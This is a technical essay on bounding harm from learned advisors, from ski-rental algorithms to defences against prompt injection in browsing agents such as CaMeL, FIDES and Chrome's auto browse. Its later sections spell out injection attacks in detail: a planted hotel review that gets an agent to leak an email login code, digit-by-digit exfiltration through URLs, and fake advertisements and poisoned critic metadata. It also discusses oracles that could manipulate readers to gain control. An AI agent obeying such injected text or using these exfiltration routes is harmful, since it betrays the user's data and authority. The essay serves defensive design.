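A skier who follows the prediction blindly buys on the first day if *y* is at least *b*, and otherwise rents forever. This is optimal when the prediction is right, but if the model predicts a short season and the season never ends, the rent the skier pays has no limit. It is safer to ignore the prediction, rent for *b* − 1 days and buy on day *b*. This never costs more than twice the optimum, and no other rule without predictions or randomness can guarantee a better ratio to the optimum for every *b*.

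Kumar and colleagues combine the two approaches with a number λ between 0 and 1, which sets how cautious the skier is about the prediction. If the model predicts at least *b* days, the skier buys at the start of day λ*b*. If it predicts fewer, the skier buys at the start of day *b*/λ. Both days are rounded up to whole numbers. The rule guarantees:

cost ≤ (1 + λ) × optimum, if the prediction is perfect

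cost ≤ (1 + 1/λ) × optimum, whatever the prediction

The proof is short. Suppose the model predicts a long season. The skier rents for less than λ*b* days and then buys, so the total is at most *b* + λ*b*. If the season really is long, the optimum is *b*, so the ratio is at most 1 + λ. The worst case is a season that ends on the day the skier buys. The optimum is then at least λ*b*, so the ratio is at most (*b* + λ*b*)/(λ*b*) = 1 + 1/λ.

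If the model correctly predicts a short season, the skier rents throughout and pays the optimum. If the season is long instead, the skier pays at most *b*/λ in rent plus *b* for the skis. The optimum is *b*, so the ratio is again at most 1 + 1/λ.

With λ = 0.5, the two limits are 1.5 and 3. If the skis cost 10 units, the skier buys on day 5 after a long prediction and on day 20 after a short one:

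| Prediction | Actual season | Skier's cost | Optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 days | 30 days | 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| At least 10 days | 5 days | 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Fewer than 10 days | 6 days | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Fewer than 10 days | 30 days | 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

The worst case of 3 is higher than the 2 that the skier could guarantee by ignoring the model, so using advice means accepting a worse guarantee in return for a better result when the advice is good. Setting λ = 0.1 gives limits of 1.1 and 11, which is reasonable only if the model is very reliable. As λ approaches 1, both limits approach 2 and the prediction stops affecting when the skier buys.

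Choosing the buying day at random improves both limits. For expensive skis and λ = 0.5, the formulas of Kumar and colleagues give an expected cost of at most about 1.27 times the optimum with a perfect prediction, and at most about 2.54 times the optimum however wrong the prediction is. These limits apply to the average over the random choice, so a particular skier can pay more. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) lists later extensions of the ski-rental result and similar work on scheduling jobs and managing caches.

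Deciding when to unload a model's idle process is a ski-rental problem for a browser. Keeping the process in memory for another minute is like renting, and unloading it is like buying, because the browser will have to restart it at the next request. A learned predictor could estimate when that request will come, and the ski-rental rule would limit the loss even if an attacker controlled the estimate. The developers would first have to express memory use and restart delay in the same unit.

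That requirement makes the method hard to use for phishing warnings, because there is no obvious way to weigh an annoying warning against a stolen password. A ratio is also uninformative if the best possible loss is zero, as it is when the browser could have warned about every phishing page and no others. Bounds like these suit decisions about resources, where the host can measure the loss and recover from it.

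### Checking advice and falling back

A host can also use advice freely during normal operation and switch to a simpler rule before a serious failure. Lui Sha described this approach, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple controller that engineers understand thoroughly, and a small piece of decision logic that switches between them. Sha compares it to the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older control laws of the 747.

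The decision logic checks whether the simple controller could still recover from the state the complex controller's choices lead to. It doesn't need to judge whether those choices are wise. Suppose a learned model controls the cooling of a data centre whose servers fail at 35°C. The simple controller runs every cooler at full power, but the temperature can rise another 3°C before that takes effect, so the decision logic has to switch to it by 32°C.

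Simplex therefore needs a fallback that is good enough, a reliable measurement of the current state, and enough time to switch. The decision logic and the fallback also become part of the trusted computing base. The local safety checks in Google's 2018 data-centre cooling system served a similar purpose.

Phishing detection is harder to fit into this design. The browser can fall back to its list of known phishing sites, but it has no measurement, like a thermometer reading, to check the advice against. If the advisor wrongly labels a page *safe*, nothing measurable happens until someone misuses the stolen password. The browser can check for crashes, late replies and sudden changes in how often each label appears, but these checks detect a broken advisor more easily than one that an attacker has fooled on a single page.

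Checking individual answers works better when a correct answer is hard to find but easy to verify. If an advisor proposes a route through a maze, a few lines of code can confirm that the route never crosses a wall. No short program can confirm that a page isn't deceptive, so the host has to check the advisor's answer with another fallible classifier. That helps only if the two classifiers don't make the same mistakes. For some advice, the host can check the proposed action instead, as Chrome does for its browsing agent.

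LLVM also has an option, off by default, that uses the learned inliner only when the calling function rarely runs and leaves other inlining decisions to the hand-written rules. Bad advice then mainly affects code whose speed hardly matters. A browser could similarly ignore the phishing advisor on sites where the user has had an account for years, although it would miss an attack on one of those sites.

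### When acceptable choices add up to harm

Options that are acceptable one at a time may not be acceptable in large numbers. Trofin and colleagues set a hard limit on total program growth from inlining because a misbehaving model could make a program so large that later compiler stages would take far too long to process it, even if each inlining decision was legal.

LLVM compiles a program in separate units called modules. In the current code, it stops consulting the model once a module has more than doubled in size. After that, it normally inlines only where the programmer has required it. If each inlining made a module 1% larger, LLVM would stop consulting the model after the 70th. The limit applies to each module separately, so a program with 1,000 modules could still almost double in size without any of them reaching the limit.

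A ratio like the one in the ski-rental problem doesn't grow with repetition, but only if the decisions are independent. If 1,000 independent decisions each cost at most three times their optimum, the total cost is at most three times the total optimum. Inlining decisions aren't independent, because each one changes the size of the functions that the next one might copy.

For the phishing browser, the most likely cumulative harm is that users stop paying attention to warnings. One unnecessary warning is a minor annoyance, but someone who sees 20 a day will probably learn to dismiss them all. When there are unusually many warnings, it is better to require a second opinion for each one than to show at most three a day. The second opinion keeps some protection in place, whereas an attacker might use up the daily limit with harmless pages that trigger warnings before sending the victim to a phishing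 site.

Harm can also come from a pattern in the choices rather than their number. A poisoned advisor might label small online shops *suspicious* slightly more often than large ones. No single label would look wrong, and the total number of warnings could stay normal. Developers need to compare results across many sites to find such a pattern, which may require keeping records they would otherwise delete under data minimisation. A sequence of choices can also carry a long hidden message.

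### Persuasion and fixed lists of answers

When an advisor writes text for a person, that person acts as the host. The text may persuade them to transfer money, enter a password or ignore a warning. The browser can check the length and format of a summary, but neither determines how convincing it is.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people classify reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system. Explanations made them more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A fluent explanation in a phishing warning might therefore increase trust in false alarms as much as in real ones.

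In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate persuasion by having nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with language models. Training the models to persuade increased their effect on people's opinions by up to 51%, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Changing a stated opinion is easier than getting someone to hand over a password, so the size of the effect may not carry over to such requests. The result still shows that persuasiveness is a poor sign of good advice.

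Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) propose a stricter arrangement in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. An oracle, in their sense, is an AI system that only answers questions. They worry that a very capable oracle might write answers that manipulate its readers into giving it more control. Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a short list that people have prepared, and its reward depends only on how good that one answer proves to be. Each question is a separate episode, so the oracle should have no reason to give a worse answer now to gain influence later.

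The fixed list is the stronger of these protections because it doesn't depend on the system's objective. Even if training fails to produce a system whose objective is limited to the current question, the system can only choose one of the listed answers. A filter for manipulative text gives no such guarantee, since it has to recognise every kind of manipulation.

One objection is that many useful answers, such as a proof or the design of a machine, can't be listed in advance. Users could build up such an answer through many small choices, but this gradually removes the protection. The answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can select one of about a million results. Nobody will have checked them all, and a plan assembled from harmless answers may be harmful.

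Whether an option is acceptable can also depend on the case. A list of five common medicines may be reasonable for most patients and still include one that could kill a patient with an allergy. Someone, or some reliable code, has to remove that option before the oracle chooses. LLVM does this by checking legality separately for each call. Medicine has no equally dependable check, so a fixed list would offer less protection there.

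Even an oracle that only picks one option from a list can make its prediction come true. If it picks which of three banks will fail and people believe it, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, which earns the oracle its reward for a correct prediction. Armstrong and O'Rorke address this with a separate design, the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer. The reward depends on how well the unseen answer matches what happened, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. This design requires withholding some answers and works only if an automatic process can score them.

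These objections barely apply to the phishing advisor's four labels, because its developers can list the consequences of each label and a warning doesn't change whether a page is phishing. A page summariser can't choose from a fixed list of outputs, because nobody can write summaries of every page beforehand. Its developers can still separate the summary from the reader's most consequential actions, for instance by leaving out links and payment buttons and showing the site's real address next to the text.

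## Advisors that read hostile content and propose actions

An attacker who fools the hypothetical phishing advisor can cause a wrong label but little else. A browsing agent, a language model that operates websites for the user, is much harder to contain. It reads pages that an attacker may have written, it can see the user's private data, and the browser uses the user's authority to carry out the actions it proposes. It therefore has all three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two, and removing any of them would prevent it from doing much of what people want.

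### How an agent carries data between websites

Suppose the user asks the browser's agent to find a hotel for the dates in an email. The user has logged in to a webmail site, and one hotel's page contains a review by an attacker. The review tells any AI agent to find the latest login code in the user's email and post it as a public question about the hotel. If the model follows this instruction, the data moves as follows:

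1. The hotel site's renderer sends the page's text, including the review, to the browser process, which passes it to the model.
2. The model asks the browser to open the user's email.
3. The webmail site's renderer sends the text of the emails to the browser process, which passes that to the model too.
4. The model asks the browser to type the login code into the hotel site's question box and submit it.
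5. The browser process sends the code to the hotel site's renderer, and the attacker reads it on the public page.

Site Isolation keeps the two sites in separate renderers, but the model receives text from both and has no internal boundary between them. The attack therefore works without any process reading another's memory or sending an invalid message. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a compromised, unrestricted agent as effectively a way around Site Isolation. The browser is also a confused deputy, because it uses the user's login on behalf of whoever wrote the review.

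A tighter sandbox around the model wouldn't prevent an attack through hostile text, because the model can propose a harmful action without access to files or the network. The developers have to keep hostile text from determining the agent's actions. AirGapAgent does something similar for data, by selecting what an agent may disclose before another party can influence the choice.

### Two models and a controller

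*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can issue tool calls, such as sending an email. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools, and the design assumes that an attacker may control it at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes information between the models.

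If the user asks for a summary of their latest email, the system works like this:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it in a variable. It tells the privileged model the variable's name but not its contents.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of that variable. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model.
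4. The controller stores the summary in a second variable and again reveals only the name.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to display the second variable, and the user sees the summary.

Instructions in the email can spoil the summary, but they can't make the privileged model request a different tool, because it never reads the email or the summary. Willison allows an exception for answers chosen from a fixed list of categories, which would cover the phishing advisor's labels. The controller can check that the quarantined model's answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model.

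Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. An attacker can also use the summary to persuade the user to copy private data into the attacker's website.

### CaMeL

Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this pattern. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to open the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and send it. But if an attacker has added text to the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's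 address. The agent then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues' system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds rules about where data may go:

1. The privileged model sees only the user's request. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
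3. When the program needs a detail from untrusted text, the interpreter asks the quarantined model for it and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call and the tags on its arguments and either allows or refuses it.

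In the example, Bob's supposed address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes. A policy for sending email might allow only recipients the user already trusts, and ask the user to approve any others. The CaMeL paper calls the tags capabilities, although they describe data and, unlike Hardy's capabilities, don't themselves grant access.

The quarantined model's task is easier than the privileged model's, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. If it does, the company that supplies the privileged model never receives the contents of the user's email.

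CaMeL depends on someone writing good policies and keeping them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that users who must approve too many actions may start approving everything. CaMeL is also limited because each policy checks one tool call at a time. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that analyses a security alert and then disconnects a computer from the network, a step that requires the incident response team's approval. If the plan leaves out the approval, CaMeL detects this only at the last step, after the agent has done all the analysis.

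CaMeLoT checks the plan before it runs. It converts the plan's code into a diagram of possible states, and a model checker examines every path through the diagram for rule violations. If it finds one, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can revise the plan. Because the diagram simplifies loops, the check sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as who may read a particular document, can only be checked while the plan runs.

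### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to write its plan without access to any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible Microsoft design in which the planning model chooses one step at a time. The model receives trustworthy results from earlier steps, and variable names in place of untrustworthy ones.

Ordinary code gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label, which records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every part is, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a budget, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a salary list, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

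Before running a tool, the code can apply two policies. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it and its arguments came from trusted data. The second allows information to go to a recipient only if the information's label lists that recipient as a reader. Developers can relax the first policy for particular arguments, for example to let the agent send an untrusted summary to a recipient the user named.

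Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to the calendar. Costa and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The planning model asks for the emails. The code labels their text untrusted and stores it in a variable.
2. The planning model asks a quarantined model whether the variable contains a meeting request. The code accepts only yes or no, and stores the answer in another variable.
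3. The planning model looks at the answer. It has now received one bit of untrusted information.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a third variable.
5. The planning model asks to create the calendar entry from that variable, without reading it, and the code checks the policy.

A strict policy would block the calendar entry if it depended on even one untrusted bit. FIDES can record an answer's type in its label, so developers can write a policy that accepts a yes or no but refuses free text. An attacker can still get a false meeting into the calendar, but can't make the agent forward the user's email.

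FIDES restricts direct copying of data, but an observer may still infer some of it from the agent's behaviour. If the agent contacts one shop when a private document mentions an illness and another when it doesn't, the shops may learn something about the document without receiving it. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because noninterference would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read something private. The guarantee also doesn't cover timing or the sizes of network messages.

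### What separation costs

*AgentDojo* (2024), the usual benchmark for these designs, has 97 tasks for the agent and originally had 629 attack cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the tasks cover office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. The attacker's text appears where untrusted data normally would, such as in an email, and ordinary code checks the final state to determine whether the attack succeeded.

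Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With the policy checks switched off, attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding untrusted data in variables lets the agent complete more tasks without breaking the policies.

The result of zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A developer doesn't know in advance where attackers will write, and the policies can't stop an attack that arrives in data labelled trusted. The test shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but it doesn't measure how often developers would label data correctly in practice.

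The table shows how many tasks the agents completed when not under attack. The second column gives the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads while doing the task.

| Setting | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
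| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average across the four settings, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50%. Travel was the exception. The policies let many travel tools run even after the agent had read untrusted data, so the checks did not lower the ordinary agent's completion rate, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate in travel from 41% to 68%.

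A better model can't recover all the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks these deliberately, because the code can't tell whether a bill that requests a payment is genuine.

CaMeL has the same difficulty, more severely. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports that on a wider set of recorded agent runs, CaMeL blocked 99.3% of the attacks and completed only 31.0% of the legitimate tasks. Nearly all of its successes were on AgentDojo's tasks. It completed none of the tasks for three other agents, which handled shopping, daily life and the code-sharing site GitHub, because the privileged model could not write a complete plan in advance. These tasks come from AgentDyn, a benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) describes as emphasising changing plans and helpful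 instructions from third parties. *Agent-Sentry* presents a competing defence, so its researchers have a reason to choose tests on which CaMeL does badly, but these tests cover work that people want agents to do, such as shopping and handling bug reports.

#### Planning for a screen the model can't see

An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking seems even less suited to planning in advance. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether advance planning could work for such an agent. Their privileged model writes a plan with branches for the situations it expects, such as a cookie notice covering the page. While the plan runs, a quarantined model examines each screenshot and answers questions about it, and the interpreter uses the answers to pick a branch.

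The plans average 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with about 5 calls and 52 lines for AgentDojo, and about half of each plan consists of alternatives that don't run. Of 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without separation, the separated version completed 28% on its first attempt and 57% when it had five attempts. Achieving 57% in practice would require a way to recognise which attempt succeeded.

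CaMeL used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. FIDES used about 30 times as many, because it sends the whole history back to the planning model at every step. Its flexibility therefore requires a lot of tokens on long tasks, although Costa and colleagues had not tried to make the system efficient.

Foerster and colleagues take these results as evidence that many tasks are more predictable than they look. Instructing the privileged model to check the screen before each action raised the number of tasks completed from 11 to 35 out of 60, with three attempts at each. Most of the remaining differences came from the quality of the planning model, so they expect the performance loss from separation to shrink as models improve. This reply is convincing for routine tasks, such as changing a setting in a known program. It doesn't help with a request such as "do whatever my landlord's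 email asks", where the plan has to come from the untrusted text.

Foerster and colleagues also found that an attacker can steer a fixed plan without adding a step to it. If the plan is to close any cookie notice, an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The quarantined model then reports the position of the advertisement's button, and the agent clicks through to the attacker's site. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure caught one kind of advertisement but not another. A second model, asked to check the first, failed to catch an advertisement with specially altered pixels. The researchers left out the data policies of CaMeL and FIDES, which are hard to apply here because a click at a given position on the screen could close a notice or delete an account, depending on what is displayed there.

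The 2025 paper *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, as quoted by Conffab, considers it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current kinds of language model. It recommends giving up some generality and building agents that deliberately can't perform arbitrary tasks. For example, an agent that only fills in forms from a saved address can follow strict rules and still do what its users expect.

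### Chrome's browsing agent

Google wanted a general-purpose agent in Chrome, and chose a looser design. Parker described it in December 2025, and Google launched the agent as auto browse in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). The dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design, but Chrome's planner, a Gemini model, reads the web pages itself. This lets it adapt to whatever it finds, but Parker accepts that it also makes the planner inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. Google trains the planner against known attacks and marks web content so that the model gives it less weight than the user's instructions. Because these measures sometimes fail, Google designed the other protections to work without relying on them.

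#### The critic

After the planner proposes an action, a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic sees metadata about the action but no unfiltered web content. If the user asked for a T-shirt and the planner proposes to open their email, the critic should veto it. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and can try something else. After repeated failures, it can hand control back to the user.

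In CaMeL, the model that chooses the actions never reads hostile text, whereas in Chrome it does, and a critic that doesn't read the text can only refuse its actions. Chrome's design allows far more tasks, but the security of each action depends on the critic's judgement.

#### Origin sets

Agent Origin Sets limit which websites an agent can use for a task. The agent may read pages from origins in the read-only set, and may also click and type on pages from origins in the read-writable set. If a page contains a frame from an origin in neither set, such as an advertisement, the browser doesn't show that frame to the model.

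When the planner proposes a new origin, a gating function decides whether it is relevant to the task. For navigation, this function is a variant of the critic that also doesn't see untrusted web content. The gating function also checks any new origin that a page navigates to on its own.

In the hotel example, the webmail site could be read-only, the chosen hotel's site read-writable, and an unrelated site in neither set. The agent could not send the login code to the unrelated site, but it could still post the code on the hotel's site, because the task requires reading the email and typing on that site. Origin sets limit where data can go, but they don't stop the agent from sending secret data along with useful data to a permitted site.

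Chrome's first version tracked only the read-writable set. With a single set, the browser can't record that an agent may read a site but not type into it. If the agent compares prices on five hotel sites and books on one, all five have to be read-writable, so an attacker who controls any of them can try to collect the user's data through that site's forms.

Chrome also uses ordinary software to check addresses that the model writes, and allows only known, public ones. Without this check, a compromised planner could put a login code into the address of a page on the attacker's server, and opening the page would deliver the code. An address containing a fresh six-digit code is unlikely to be known already. An attacker might get around the check by publishing ten pages, one for each digit, and having the agent open the page for each digit of the code in order, as in the earlier attack on Claude,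 unless Google's definition of a known address rules this out.

#### What the published code does

The code that handles the agent's navigation in Chromium (2025) shows how much of this runs as fixed rules in the browser. When the agent is about to open an address, the browser goes through these steps:

1. It consults lists of allowed and blocked addresses, including any that an employer has set. A match settles the decision.
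2. It allows navigation within the same origin.
3. It checks whether the destination is a sensitive site, unless the user has already approved that origin during the task.
4. It allows a destination that isn't sensitive if the agent has already used that origin in the task, or if Google's server has told the agent to use it.
5. Any remaining destination is either sensitive or new. For a sensitive one, the browser asks the user. For a new one, it can ask Google's server, ask the user, or simply continue.

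By default, Chromium (2025) asks before opening sensitive sites but does not check new origins, so it would open a new, non-sensitive site without asking anyone. The defaults also let the agent's tool requests implicitly add to the permitted origins. In a trial mode, the browser asks the server about each new origin but only records the answer.

These defaults don't establish how Chrome behaves for users, because Google can change such settings remotely, and its server may apply the gating function before it sends an instruction to the browser. The data that Chromium (2025) attaches to a task has a field for added writable origins but none for read-only ones, which matches Parker's account of the first version. One setting hides frames from other sites in the agent's screenshots, but it belongs to a screenshot method that is off by default.

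#### Enforced rules and model judgements

Chrome's protections fail in different ways depending on whether ordinary code or a model makes the decision:

| Protection | What decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping saved passwords from the model | Browser code, with the user approving each sign-in | The user approves the wrong sign-in |
| Asking before opening a bank or medical site | A list of sensitive sites, then the user | The site isn't on the list |
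| Restricting addresses that the model writes | A check for known, public addresses | The attacker prepares suitable addresses in advance |
| Hiding frames from other origins | Browser code, using a set that a model helped to choose | The model admits the wrong origin |
| Adding an origin to the task | The gating function | It misjudges what is relevant |
| Vetoing an action | The critic | It misjudges what the user wants |
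| Asking before a purchase, payment or message | Rules and models, then the user | The browser doesn't recognise the action as important |
| Detecting injected instructions on a page | A classifier | The attack is unlike those it has learned |

Developers can test an enforced rule exhaustively and fix any gaps they find. With a model, they can only estimate how often it errs, and an attacker can keep rewriting a page until one version works. Hiding frames relies on both a model and a rule. The model helps decide which origins are in the set, and the rule then stops the planner from seeing pages from any other origin, whatever their wording.

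The confirmations before purchases give less protection than they seem to. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before consequential actions, and that Google is still improving the classifiers involved. Users also approve things they shouldn't, as most testers did in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment.

Google tests the agent with automatically generated hostile websites. The tests focus on user comments, advertisements and attacks that could cause lasting harm. Google also pays researchers up to $20,000 for breaking the agent's security boundaries. Parker gives no figures for how often the test attacks succeed, so it's hard to say how much the critic adds.

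#### When the metadata contains the attacker's text

The critic is safest if the metadata it receives contains nothing an attacker wrote. This is hard to arrange because a useful description of an action often includes words from the page. Parker says only that web content can't poison the critic directly, and doesn't list the fields the critic receives.

Suppose the user asks the agent to buy a kettle on a marketplace where anyone can sell. An attacker lists a £200 gift card under the name "Kettle, 1.7 litres, the one the user asked for", and a fake review leads the planner to choose it. If the critic receives only the proposed action, a click on a marketplace button, nothing in its input shows that the purchase is wrong. If it also receives the product name, the attacker has written part of its input, and the name makes the purchase look correct. The name could also contain an instruction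 to approve. Willison warned in 2023 that when one model reads hostile text and passes its output to another, the output can carry the attack.

An attack can succeed by falsifying a detail, without injecting any instruction. If the user asks the agent to pay a plumber's invoice and an attacker has changed the account number on the page, the payment still has the right amount and purpose. A critic that checks only whether an action suits the user's goal can't detect that the account is wrong. The CaMeL paper identifies the same gap in the dual-model pattern.

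The critic's feedback may help an attacker too. If the critic stops 90% of harmful proposals and each attempt is independent, a planner that tries three times gets at least one through about 27% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but a planner that receives a reason for each veto may well improve on its last attempt.

Chrome's developers could reduce these risks by having browser code write the metadata. The type of action would come from a fixed list, the origin from the browser's own records, and the price from a field that accepts only a number. If the user's request included a price limit, ordinary code could then reject a £200 kettle without calling a model. The critic would receive a tag giving the source of any page text instead of the text itself, as in CaMeL. It would have less information about each action, so it would have to refuse more legitimate ones or let more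 harmful ones through.

For payments, the browser could apply a CaMeL-style policy in addition to the critic. An account number from a web page would always require the user's approval, however well the payment seemed to fit the request, and the browser would show the number next to the one it had previously used for that plumber. This would add a prompt only when the agent pays someone new or the details have changed, so users would have fewer prompts to tire of.
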